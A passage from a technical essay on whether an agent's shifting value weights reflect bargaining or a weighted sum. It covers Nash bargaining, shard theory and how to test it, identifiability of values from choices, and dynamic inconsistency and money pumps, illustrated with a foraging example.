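In the first case, the agent must give up two points of value 2 for each point of value 1, and in the second it must give up only one. An observer who fitted a weighted sum would conclude that the relative weight on value 1 had halved, although neither value had changed and nothing like a predator had appeared. The weights alone also don't determine the outcome here, because at weights of 2:1 every combination in the first row totals 10. We need the product to explain why the agent picks (2.5, 5).

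Dividing each gain by (u_i − d_i) puts the utilities in units where each party has gained 1. In those units, the outcome gives the highest total and divides the gains equally. As Rachmilevitch explains, Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that Nash's solution is the only one with this property that doesn't depend on the original units. In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (2022), Garrabrant extends the argument to groups whose members count unequally, and suggests using Nash's solution whenever we can't compare people's utilities directly. An agent's values may be hard to compare in the same way, since food and safety have no obvious common unit.

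### Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution

Nash's version of IIA is the most disputed of the four requirements. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule that violates it. Under their rule, each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained:

(u_1 − d_1)/(a_1 − d_1) = (u_2 − d_2)/(a_2 − d_2)

where a_i is the best outcome for party i that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement.

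On both frontiers in the table, this gives the same result as Nash's rule. But suppose that in the second case, value 2 can no longer score more than 6. Nash's solution stays at (5, 5), because that outcome is still available. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution moves to (6.25, 3.75), because value 2's largest possible gain has fallen from 10 to 6.

Nash's rule has an awkward feature too. Suppose the best outcomes are (0, 10), (7.5, 7.5) and (10, 0), along with lotteries between them. Both rules choose (7.5, 7.5). If (10, 7) then becomes available, the agent can achieve more of value 2 than before at every level of value 1 between 0 and 10. Yet Nash's rule now chooses (10, 7), so value 2 falls from 7.5 to 7. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule raises both values to about 7.7.

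Other rules fall between these positions. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) relaxes Nash's requirement so that the outcome can respond to shifts in bargaining power, and its solutions use newly calculated weights for each possible outcome. A bargain can therefore violate Nash's IIA. Satisfying IIA doesn't confirm that there is a bargain, because an agent with fixed weights satisfies it too.

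### Multiplying policies is not a bargain

The logarithmic pool in the previous section resembles Nash's rule in that both multiply, but the pool multiplies the probabilities that separate policies give to an option, which amounts to adding up the scores. Suppose one option scores (9, 1) and another (4, 4), with disagreement at (0, 0). The pool ranks the first option higher because its sum is 10 rather than 8, while Nash's rule ranks the second higher because its product is 16 rather than 9.

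The pool also has no disagreement point, since adding a constant to all of one value's scores leaves the pool's probabilities unchanged. So adding logits isn't in itself bargaining, though a network's earlier layers could still compute the weights of a bargain.

### Two selves choosing an option

*Reason-based choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) uses bargaining to explain the attraction and compromise effects. It models a person as two inner selves, each of which ranks the options by a different criterion. Each self scores an option by the number of available options that rank below it. The person chooses the option whose lower score is highest.

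We can also describe the rule as a search for agreement. If both selves have the same favourite, the person chooses it. Otherwise, each self lists its top two options, then its top three, and so on until the lists overlap.

For the forager, one self ranks sites by food and the other by safety. When only A (food 8, safety 3) and B (food 3, safety 7) are available, each beats the other on one criterion, so the lower of each site's two scores is 0 and they tie. The next case adds the version of site C with food 7 and safety 0.

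| | Options beaten on food | Options beaten on safety | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Site B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Site C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The forager now chooses site A, which is the attraction effect. Range normalisation produced the same choices, with A and B tied until C was added, so we can't tell from this menu whether the forager bargains or uses a weighted sum.

The bargain and range normalisation give different results if C is replaced with site D, which has food 5 and safety 5. D is second on both criteria, so the lower of its two scores is 1, while the lower score for A and B is 0. The two selves therefore choose D. Range normalisation ranks D last, with a total of 2.25 against 2.35 for each of the others, and no positive fixed weights would rank it first. De Clippel and Eliaz point out that adding the two scores instead of taking the lower one also produces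 the attraction effect, but not the compromise effect. On this menu, all three sums are 2.

The rule also fits Simonson's battery experiment, which range-based weights couldn't explain. The middle battery lasts 12 hours on one menu and 14 on the other, and the rule picks the middle one each time. But the third battery was unavailable, so we have to assume that people counted it anyway. The rule also doesn't explain why at least a third of people chose differently.

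De Clippel and Eliaz prove that their rule is the only one that treats the two selves alike and satisfies a list of other requirements, including efficiency and versions of both effects. They also show how to test it without knowing the person's criteria. Under this rule, if someone always chooses x over y when only those two are available, both selves must prefer x. Someone who is torn between every pair among three options must settle on a single one when offered all three.

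The rule ignores the size of differences, which is a weakness. A site with food 7.9 and safety 3.1 would beat A and B as a compromise, although it is nearly identical to A. De Clippel and Eliaz acknowledge that calling such an option a compromise may be less reasonable.

### Competing for votes

The AI researchers Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built agents that divide their belief between moral theories. The theories' scores have no common unit, much like food and safety. One of their methods, *variance voting*, adds the scores with weights

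w_i = C_i/σ_i

where C_i is the agent's degree of belief in theory i, and σ_i measures how much the theory's scores vary between actions. The other, *Nash voting*, gives each theory a budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and training teaches each theory to spend them to its own advantage. It takes its name from Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, and not from Nash's bargaining solution.

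Both methods were tested on a trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. In one version, the agent can also trigger a "doomsday" that both theories count as bad.

| | Divert the trolley | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Adding doomsday made the variance-voting agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley, although it never chose doomsday. A simplified calculation that treats the problem as one decision, with X spread evenly from 1 to 10, shows why. Doomsday makes the utilitarian scores vary 54 times as much and the deontological scores 9 times as much, so the relative weight on utilitarianism falls sixfold. With equal belief in the two theories, the value of X above which the agent diverts the trolley rises from about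 6 to about 32.

The Nash-voting agent wasn't affected by Doomsday, but it compromised badly. In another version, it could push a large man in front of the trolley (scoring −1 for utilitarianism and −4 for deontology), divert the trolley towards two people (−2 and −1), or do nothing (−X and 0). Diverting the trolley seems a reasonable compromise when X is large. But each theory put its whole voting budget on its favourite action, so apart from minor artefacts, the agent always pushed the man or did nothing, depending on which theory it believed more.

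Nash's bargaining solution would choose the compromise, diverting. If X is 10 and disagreement gives each theory its worst outcome, the product of the theories' gains is 8 × 3 = 24 for diverting and 0 for either pushing or doing nothing. Variance voting also chose the compromise when belief was fairly evenly divided between the theories. So parts of an agent can compete strategically without reaching a good bargain, and a weighted sum can produce a result that looks more like a compromise than theirs.

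The voting agents did better when they had something to trade. When each theory had one budget of votes for two trolley problems and didn't know the stakes in the second, it sometimes saved votes if the stakes in the first were low.

### Do shards negotiate?

Shard theorists often describe shards as bidding for actions. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* tries to quantify this with two shards, one that favours eating doughnuts and one that favours being thin. Each shard's bidding power depends on the context.

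| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

The framework does not specify how to combine contexts. If there is a doughnut in the room and another next door, adding the numbers gives the doughnut shard an advantage of 15 to 2, while multiplying them gives 50 to 1. The framework would fail for an agent if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicted its behaviour, or if the function merely listed the right move for every situation.

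Despite the game-theoretic language, this table describes a gate, in which the situation sets each shard's weight. Bidding power depends on doughnuts and mirrors, but not on what either shard would get without an agreement or on what the other could gain. The shards could still bargain if, for example, they can respond to one another's plans or commit to a deal, but the framework leaves such questions to experiment.

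David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) argues that small shards are simple circuits that don't negotiate, but that we can model large, intelligent ones as playing a negotiation game. For example, someone might turn down a place at a prestigious law school because it would strengthen an egotistical side they dislike. On this account, the person's other shards steer them away from the school while those shards still can. The overview adds that if shards negotiated perfectly, the result would resemble maximising a single blended utility function.

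Others doubt that parts of one brain or network do anything as sophisticated as bargaining. The shards might merge, or a single planner might take over. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* raises the possibility that a more agentic shard, or a group of them, would eventually take control, but notes that shard theory may already assume this.

The law school example doesn't show whether the agent's values are bargaining. A planner with fixed weights would make the same choice if it predicted that law school would change what it later pursued, and scored that future by its present values. To show that there is a bargain, we need evidence that the choice depends on something that would matter only in a bargain.

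### How to test for a bargain

A gate can set the weight on safety just by detecting a predator. A bargain also requires some measure of what each value would get without an agreement, and of what the other value could get with one. Its outcome should also be efficient. The studies of the maze and Heist agents didn't test for any of these, but similar experiments could.

We can test for a disagreement point by changing what the agent gets if it takes none of the options. Suppose the forager can choose A, B or D, can't toss a coin between them, and gets nothing if it stays in its nest. Nash's products are 24, 21 and 25, so it goes to D. If we leave 2 points of food in the nest, the products become 18, 7 and 15, so it goes to A, the site with the most food. The better fallback for food shifts the bargain toward food. A gate that responds to hunger would probably reduce the weight on food instead,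 because the animal needs it less. With fixed weights, the forager would choose the same site in both cases, as long as staying in the nest is never the best option.

This test wouldn't detect every kind of bargain. De Clippel and Eliaz's rule has no separate disagreement point, so a menu with a compromise such as D is a better test for it.

We can also change how much one value could gain and see whether the weight on the other changes. Researchers could edit the part of a network that represents the food at each site, keep the predator signal the same, and measure the gate on safety. A gate that depends only on the predator wouldn't change. Under Nash's rule, the ratio of the food weight to the safety weight should equal the safety gain divided by the food gain. The size of the change matters because a gate that depends on all the available options could also respond, but we'd have no particular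 reason to expect it to follow this formula.

Another test is to double all of one value's scores, including its score at the disagreement point. With fixed, equal weights, doubling safety makes the forager switch from A to B. Under Nash bargaining, every option's product doubles, so the forager still chooses D. In a network, researchers would have to double the scores before the point where a bargain might take place, because doubling a component's final contribution to the logits would override the result. Range normalisation and variance voting also cancel out the doubling, so this test can rule out fixed weights but can't confirm a bargain.

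Efficiency is the hardest requirement to interpret. The agent from the previous section faces two equally likely situations, with options of (4, 0) or (0, 3) in X and (3, 0) or (0, 4) in Y. Its shifting weights gave it an average of 1.5 on each value. If its values struck a separate Nash bargain in each situation, with disagreement at (0, 0), it would toss a fair coin each time and average 1.75 on each. A single bargain covering both situations would choose (4, 0) in X and (0, 4) in Y, for an average of 2. An agent that averages less than 2 could therefore still be bargaining, though only within each situation, and one that reaches 2 may not be bargaining at all, since fixed, equal weights lead to the same choices.

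## Can choices reveal which values and weights are inside?

It is hard to tell a bargain from a weighted sum when we see only an agent's choices. A more basic worry is that a model with several values and shifting weights might fit any behaviour. If so, we would learn nothing about the agent by fitting the model to its choices.

### Enough rankings explain anything

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002), Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler studied a simple version of this problem. Their agent has several rankings and uses one of them on each menu. In our terms, each menu puts all the weight on one value.

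Suppose a forager choosing between two sites prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and goes to A when it has all three to choose from. No single ranking fits this cycle, but two together do.

| Menu | Choice | Ranking that explains it |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A > B > C |
| B, C | B | A > B > C |
| A, C | C | C > B > A |
| A, B, C | A | A > B > C |

Kalai and colleagues prove that with N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain the agent's choices. The proof starts with any option b that the agent doesn't choose from the full menu. For each other option, it uses a ranking that puts that option first and b second. When the agent chooses something other than b, that option's own ranking explains the choice. When the agent chooses b, some other option must be missing from the menu, and b is the highest available option in the missing option's ranking.

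Nine rankings can explain any pattern of choices among ten options, so finding nine that fit is no achievement, though finding two would be. Kalai and colleagues also prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain approaches zero.

### When we know how the values combine

This agent is very flexible because it can use any of its rankings on any menu. Fixing the rule that combines the values usually doesn't remove this flexibility. *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) models a person as several selves, each with a utility function, and a rule that combines these functions on each menu. It shows that even if a researcher knows the rule exactly, the model typically has no testable implications unless something limits the number of selves.

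They measure irrationality by counting an agent's violations of IIA, in the sense that applies to a single chooser. The forager makes one such "mistake" if it chooses B from A, B and C, but A when C is gone. The number of mistakes that a rule is guaranteed to explain rises linearly with the number of selves. The working paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), adds that a rule that doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities needs at most five "reasons", or utility functions, per mistake, outside exceptional cases. An explanation that used all five would be more complicated than the mistake it explained.

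Green and Hojman (2015) prove a similar theorem in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*. Each ranking has a fixed strength, and the rule scores an option by its positions in the rankings. If every possible ranking is equally strong, all options tie on every menu. Under almost every such rule, small changes in the strengths can then break each menu's tie in any direction. With three options, the choices depend on five gaps between scores, one for each pair and two for the full menu. There are six possible rankings, and since their strengths must add up to one, five can vary freely, which is just enough to set the five gaps.

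For example, suppose the agent has the rankings A > B > C with strength 0.3, B > A > C with strength 0.3, and C > A > B with strength 0.4. For each available option, it adds up the strengths of the rankings that place that option above the other available ones, then picks the option with the highest total.

| Menu | Support for A | Support for B | Support for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.7 | 0.3 | – | A |
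| A, C | 0.6 | – | 0.4 | A |
| B, C | – | 0.6 | 0.4 | B |
| A, B, C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | C |

C loses to each of the others alone and wins when all three are available, although the strengths never change.

Some rules can't explain every pattern of choices. A sum of scores with fixed weights always gives one ranking, however many values go into it, so it can't explain even one choice that departs from that ranking. Limiting the number of rankings also restricts what a rule can explain. Green and Hojman show that with two rankings and three options, their rules can produce a compromise effect, but not a cycle or the pattern in the table.

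### Why counting values isn't enough

The number of values we infer from choices depends on how we think the values combine. Kalai and colleagues consider a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If a single ranking determines the choice from each menu, explaining this behaviour with eight slices requires three rankings, but two values, appetite and manners, are enough if the guest weighs them together. With 100 candidates, explaining a voter who always picks the median candidate from left to right would require more than 40 rankings. Kalai and colleagues say a better explanation may be that the voter balances two opposed considerations every time.

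Choices may not reveal the rule either. Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022), in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, study a chooser who can accept several options from a menu, or none, on the advice of inner voters. The chooser might accept every option that any voter endorses, or only those that more than half endorse. These two rules can explain exactly the same behaviour, though they usually need different numbers of voters to do so.

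It matters more whether we can say in advance when each value applies. In the restaurant story, the diner uses one ranking if frog's legs are on the menu and another if they aren't. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is appealing partly because the condition is so simple. The explanation also rules out most patterns of choice. With four options, there are 20,736 possible ways to choose one option from each menu. Three rankings can explain all of them if any ranking may apply to any menu. Two rankings and one trigger, like the frog's legs, can explain at most 576, or less than 3%, and a single ranking can explain only 24.

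Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026), in *Choice via Dual Ownership*, analyse another simple condition, in which one ranking determines choices from small menus and a second replaces it as the menu grows. Adding more options after that never brings back the first ranking. This model fits a set of choices if and only if the agent makes at most one mistake along any chain of growing menus. A forager that chose A from A and B, switched to B when a third site appeared, and went back to A when a fourth appeared would refute the model, whatever the two rankings were.

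In a doctoral thesis, Petralia goes further and gives every option its own ranking. The most salient option on the menu determines which ranking applies. Without that restriction, the rankings could explain any pattern of choice, but Petralia finds that the model rules out most patterns.

### Which part is the weight?

Even if we knew the number of values and the rule for combining them, choices wouldn't tell us how to divide a value's influence into a weight and a score. For any positive number k,

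w_i(c) · v_i(a) = [k · w_i(c)] · [v_i(a)/k]

If we double the forager's safety weight and halve every site's safety score, all the totals stay the same. Choices therefore reveal only the product of weight and score, just as bets reveal only the product of probability and utility. If we assume that the scores stay fixed, choice probabilities can still show that the safety weight doubled when a predator arrived, but not whether it went from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20. Without that assumption, the scores could have doubled instead.

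We also can't tell which values the forager has. A second forager might value "overall quality", meaning food plus safety, and have a separate concern for safety that is inactive in peacetime.

| | Weights in peace | Weights with a predator | Totals in peace | Totals with a predator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and safety | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | A 11, B 10 | A 14, B 17 |
| Quality and extra safety | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | A 11, B 10 | A 14, B 17 |

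The two foragers have the same total for each site, so their choice probabilities are identical. But only the second has something like a shard that is inactive until danger appears.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They try to divide behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. If no limits are placed on how the planner can be irrational, every reward function is compatible with the behaviour. For example, an agent that maximises a reward acts exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward. The forager's formula has the same ambiguity, because a positive weight on safety has the same effect as a negative weight on danger.

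Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest way to divide an agent's behaviour into a planner and a reward often won't be the right one. Any division has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour. A planner that ignores its reward and just performs the observed actions contains little more than that, so it is about as simple as a division can be, yet it attributes no wants to the agent. Their argument depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely. Still, it means that a simple account of an agent's weights can predict its choices well without correctly identifying what it values.

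### Do shards predict more than "it is a neural network"?

Some readers of the early essays on shard theory objected that the theory adds little to the claim that an agent is a neural network. Networks learn to respond differently in different contexts, so calling these responses shards may not predict anything new. The theorems above strengthen the objection, because anyone who can keep adding shards can explain any behaviour.

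Shard theory's account of how values form can be refuted, because it rests on assumptions that could turn out to be false, such as the assumption that the brain learns from reward. But testing those assumptions doesn't help us decide whether a particular agent's choices come from shards.

A better reply is to commit to a small set of values with fixed scores and test the account in contexts not used to fit it. We can do this without knowing what the values are. Suppose a forager chooses by softmax, so we can infer from its choice probabilities how far each site's score exceeds B's. The other sites are A, C (food 2, safety 5) and D (food 5, safety 5).

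| Lead over B | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (1, 2) | Weights (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 1 | −3 | −7 |
| Site D | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Site C | −3 | −5 | −7 |

From the first two contexts, an observer who knows nothing about food or safety can work out that

C's lead = −3 × A's lead + 7 × D's lead

If the forager has only two values and their scores are fixed, this equation must hold in every context. In the third context, leads of −7 for A and −4 for D imply −7 for C, which matches its actual lead. If C's lead had been −2, two values would not have been enough. Changing the temperature wouldn't affect the test, because it multiplies all the leads by the same number. In general, refuting an account with K values this way takes at least K + 2 options and K + 1 contexts.

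We can make a stronger prediction if the weights depend on context in a simple way. Suppose the three contexts have zero, one and two predators, and each predator adds 1 to the safety weight. Then we can predict all three leads in the two-predator context before observing any choices there.

Economists have developed ways to measure how restrictive a theory is, meaning how much possible behaviour it rules out. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, generate random data and check how closely a theory can fit them. If it fits almost all of them well, its fit to real data is weak evidence for the theory. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) recommends comparing this flexibility with how well the model predicts real behaviour, since a new parameter improves the fit but also lets the model fit more of the random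 data. Counting parameters can be a misleading way to judge flexibility. According to *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), versions of two theories of risky choice range from 0.28 to 0.92 in restrictiveness, and even versions with the same number of parameters differ widely.

In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique imagine a proponent who chooses the experiment and a sceptic who doubts that any result could have contradicted the theory. They measure a theory by the largest number of observations at which this doubt can still be justified. A shard theorist who can choose the contexts and name the shards afterwards would face the same doubt.

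Predicting choices from new menus is also a demanding test. *Learnability and rationality of choice* (Kalai, 2003) proves that if an agent has a single ranking of N options, the number of examples we need to predict its other choices grows only in proportion to N. An earlier version (Kalai, 2001) conjectures that when choices genuinely combine the preferences of a large society, they can never be learned from so few examples. If something similar holds for an agent with hundreds of shards, we might be unable to predict its behaviour from a modest number of choices even if the shard account is true. But a shard model with only a few values should at least predict choices in new contexts better than an ordinary neural network trained on the same data.

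### What internal access adds

Researchers who can edit a network can distinguish between explanations that fit all the same choices. Suppose we switch off the safety component in the two foragers with identical totals when there is no predator. The first forager is left with only its food component, so A's lead over B rises from 1 to 5. The second forager's extra concern for safety was already inactive, so A's lead stays at 1.

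Even when we can look inside a network, we can't determine the absolute size of a weight. In the gated layers described earlier, doubling a neuron's "up" vector and halving its output vector leaves the network's behavior unchanged. But we can see that the neuron's activation varies with the input while its output vector stays fixed, and we can change either one separately. Weight and score are then different parts of a mechanism, so dividing the influence between them is more than a choice of notation.

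A value is probably spread over many neurons, so an experiment would first have to find a candidate component and measure how strongly it pushes the network towards each option. Suppose that, with no predator present, a safety component adds 3 to the logit of site A, 7 to B and 5 to D. If a predator's presence only doubles the component's weight, the contributions should become 6, 14 and 10, apart from any amount added equally to all three. Contributions of 6, 14 and 2 would mean that the component's scores for the sites have changed as well, because D now gets less than A.

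The researchers would then scale the component themselves, with no predator present. Because the preference reverses at 1.25, the forager should stay at A when they multiply the component by 1.2 and move to B when they multiply it by 1.3. Doubling the component should reproduce the forager's choices with a real predator present, including choices between sites that the researchers didn't use to find the component. If a real predator has further effects, a shift of weight is only part of the explanation. The researchers would also change how safe a site appears, which should change the component's score for that site but not the component's weight.

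Researchers have to measure these effects after the rest of the network has responded, because later layers can offset much of an edit. The scaling should also keep the component within its normal range, and scaling random components by the same amount should not have the same effect. The experiments on the maze and Heist agents didn't show that all these conditions held.

If a network has no component that passes such a test, a weighted sum might still predict its choices. But a developer couldn't make the network more cautious by increasing a weight on safety, because no part of the network would correspond to that weight.

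## What happens when the weights shift between decisions?

An agent may make a plan under one set of weights and have to carry it out under another. For example, the forager from the first section might plan in the morning, when its weights on food and safety are (1, 1), to feed at site A that evening. By evening its weights are (1, 2), so it goes to site B instead.

An agent is *dynamically inconsistent* when it fails to carry out an earlier plan although it has learned nothing that the plan did not account for. A forager that plans to visit site A in the morning and site B in the evening, and then does so, is consistent even though it changes sites, and one utility function over sites and times fits its choices. Inconsistency arises only when the morning and evening weights rank the same evening's options differently.

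### Plans that come undone

Economists usually assume that people give less weight to rewards that are further away. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when such people will stick to their plans. He distinguished two reasons for caring about champagne next September 26. It might be your birthday, which is a fact about the calendar and stays the same as the day approaches. Or the champagne might matter more to you simply because it is closer. With separate periods instead of Strotz's continuous time, a person at time τ maximises

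Σ_t λ(t − τ) · u(c_t, t)

where c_t is consumption at time t, u is its utility on that date, and λ is the weight for a delay of t − τ. Strotz proved that people who keep reconsidering their plans will confirm them only if λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, so that each extra period of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

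A popular alternative is *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which David Laibson used to explain saving in 1997. It applies an extra penalty to everything that isn't immediate:

u_0 + β · Σ_{t≥1} δ^t · u_t

where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β is below 1. Suppose β is 0.7, δ is 1, and an agent can collect a growing reward once.

| | Collect today | Collect tomorrow | Collect the day after |
|---|---|---|---|
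| Size of the reward | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| Worth, judged today | 10 | 9.1 | 11.9 |
| Worth, judged tomorrow | – | 13 | 11.9 |

Today, waiting for the 17 looks best. Tomorrow, the agent will prefer to take the 13.

The agent's outcome depends on how well it predicts this. A naive agent waits, expecting to take the 17, but then takes the 13. A sophisticated agent knows that if it waits, it will take the 13 tomorrow, which is worth only 9.1 today, so it takes the 10 now. An agent that can commit itself to taking the 17 does so. Valued today, the 17 is worth 1.9 points more than the 10, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 1.9 points to make that commitment.

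The sophisticated agent gets the smallest reward, although it understands itself better than the naive one does. Strotz called naive people "spendthrifts" and thought most others learn to plan consistently, with occasional lapses. One of his examples of commitment was his own choice to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He thought people would commit themselves more often if they were surer of what they would need later.

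### Fixed weights can have the same effect

An agent can abandon its plans even if the weights on its values never change. Suppose an agent has two equally weighted values that score rewards in the same way but discount the future differently, with discount factors of 0.9 for value 1 and 0.5 for value 2. A reward t periods away is multiplied by 0.9^t under value 1 and 0.5^t under value 2, so the influence of value 1 relative to value 2 is (0.9/0.5)^t = 1.8^t. The agent can choose between 10 points at some date and 14 points one period later.

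| Periods until the earlier reward | Influence of value 1 relative to value 2 | Total for 10 points | Total for 14 points, one period later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 19.6 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 14 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 357 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

The agent plans to wait for the 14 points, but takes the 10 once they are available immediately. Its choices would be consistent if it had only one of the two values. With only value 1 it would always wait, because 0.9 × 14 is more than 10, and with only value 2 it would never wait.

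Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that a group's preferences are inconsistent over time for any fixed positive weights on its members, as long as the members have the same utility function for each period's consumption and at least two of them have different discount factors. The further off the rewards are, the closer the group's trade-offs are to those of its most patient member. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group gives a reward t periods away a weight of exactly 1/(1 + t), the *hyperbolic* discounting that psychologists had proposed for individuals. Jackson and Yariv suggest that one person's inconsistency could arise in the same way, from several motives that are each consistent.

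Combining the values in a cleverer way wouldn't avoid the problem. Jackson and Yariv consider a group whose members all share a single stream of consumption. Each member discounts at a constant rate and has a smooth utility function that rises with consumption. The group's utility function must also be smooth, and it must respect unanimity, which means that if every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group. They prove that such a group can be time consistent only if it adopts one member's discount factor and ignores everyone whose discount factor is different.

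We can see why if we give our agent a compromise discount factor of 0.7 and offer it a change that adds 4.7 points now, subtracts 14 next period, and adds 10 the period after that.

| Discount factor | Effect of the change |
|---|---|
| 0.9 (value 1) | 4.7 − 12.6 + 8.1 = +0.2 |
| 0.5 (value 2) | 4.7 − 7.0 + 2.5 = +0.2 |
| 0.7 (compromise) | 4.7 − 9.8 + 4.9 = −0.2 |

Both values favour the change, but the consistent compromise rejects it.

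The theorem depends on a strong definition of time consistency, which requires the group to rank two streams the same way when both start a period later. Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that a group can carry out its plans without meeting this requirement if it gives up *time invariance*, the property of judging the same delays the same way on every date. In our example, the agent would have to keep using the weights it gave each date when it made the plan. Ten periods later, value 1 would still have 357 times as much weight as value 2, even for immediate rewards.

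So this agent keeps to its plans only if the weights on its present choices shift. Resetting the weights to be equal every period makes it inconsistent. An observer who saw them move from 1:1 to 357:1 might conclude that the agent's priorities had drifted, even though it was carrying out its original plan. But the impatient value would soon have almost no influence, so this is hard to call a lasting compromise.

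### Taking the forager's food

A well-known argument against inconsistent preferences is that other people can exploit them. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) explains that a money pump leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Suppose the forager holds the right to feed at site B. Every morning, a trader offers A in exchange for B and a quarter of a unit of food, and every evening the trader offers B back in exchange for A and the same amount of food. Food has a weight of 1 at both times, so each payment subtracts 0.25 points. The forager accepts every offer because A leads by one point in the morning and B leads by three in the evening. After ten days, it has paid five units of food and is back at B.

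Whether the agent has done anything wrong depends on when it eats. If it feeds every morning and every evening, then A in the morning and B in the evening are different outcomes, and switching between them gets it what it wants. When each meal is scored by the weights at the time, it gets 11 + 17 − 0.5 = 27.5 points a day, compared with 27 if it stayed at B.

Now suppose that the rights apply only to next winter, and the forager will spend the winter at whichever site it holds when winter begins. The time of day when it trades doesn't affect how much food or safety it will find there. If it had kept B, it would have the same site and five more units of food, which is better by both its morning and evening weights.

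Even the forager that eats twice a day can lose out. If it loses 0.75 points per swap, it would still accept both offers, losing 1.5 points a day to improve its breakfast by one point. It does this because it ignores the loss from swapping back. A forager that looked a few hours ahead would stay at B.

Calling the trades a loss also assumes that the forager cares about something throughout. This forager does, since it wants food at all hours. If its morning and evening weights had nothing in common, no result would be worse by both sets of weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* focuses on agents whose choices serve their own lasting concerns badly, and notes that inconsistency may be inevitable for someone without such concerns.

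### Does foresight protect the agent?

A forager that knows about the evening offer can avoid the winter pump. It sees in the morning that if it buys A, it will swap back in the evening and end up with B and half a unit less food, so it keeps B. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard money pump, but describes others that work even on agents who think ahead. Those pumps involve an agent with cyclic preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

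We can build a similar case for the forager. On the morning of the last day before winter, it holds A and knows that a trader will come that evening and offer B in return for A and 2.5 units of food. It also knows it will accept, because by its evening weights B minus the payment scores 14.5 and A scores 14. But by its morning weights, that result scores only 7.5. Someone now offers to keep the trader away in return for three units of food. The forager accepts, because keeping A and giving up the three units scores 8 by its morning weights.

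The forager already had A, and it could have kept it without giving anything up by turning down both offers. That would have been better by either set of weights. But in the morning it can't rely on itself to refuse in the evening, so foresight only leads it to give something up in exchange for a commitment.

Gustafsson argues that such a result counts against the structure of an agent's preferences, even if each choice makes sense given those preferences. But his arguments assume constant preferences throughout the series of choices. The forager's preferences change, and they contain no cycle at any one time. The forager is more like two people who share a bank account and spend money on blocking each other's purchases. They waste money, but that doesn't prove that either has irrational preferences.

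The forager could also make a plan in the morning and stick to it, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. Gustafsson objects that this means acting against what you prefer, all things considered, at the moment of choice. If making the plan changes your preferences instead, you avoid the trouble only by giving up the preferences that caused it. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* finds, however, that sticking to plans can make people with changing tastes less vulnerable to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets or trades that guarantees a loss. Whether an agent sticks to its plans matters more for predicting whether it will lose money than whether doing so is rational.

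Machina's (1989) *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* defends agents whose attitudes to risk don't fit expected utility. Arguments that such agents must abandon their plans assume that the agents ignore risks they have already run. Machina replies that a past risk can still matter. For example, a mother with one treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to choosing a child herself. After the toss, she gives the treat to the winner and has no wish to toss again, because both children have had their chance. This defence works well for the mother but not for the forager, whose evening choice depends on the hour rather than on any earlier risk.

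Foresight also requires the agent to predict its own future weights. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin argued in 2003 that people expect their future tastes to be too similar to their present ones, which they called *projection bias*. In their simple model,

predicted utility = (1 − α) · actual future utility + α · present utility

where α measures the bias. In the morning, the forager would predict an evening safety weight of 2 − α instead of 2. If α is above 0.75, it doesn't expect to prefer B at all. If α is 0.5, it expects B to lead by one point, when in fact B will lead by three. It would then expect to refuse the trader's price of 2.5 units, and so wouldn't pay to keep the trader away. That evening, it would accept.

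### Would such an agent settle on one utility function?

An agent whose weights shift for no good reason can often get more of everything it values by using the same weights in every situation. If it could modify itself, it might therefore adopt fixed weights.

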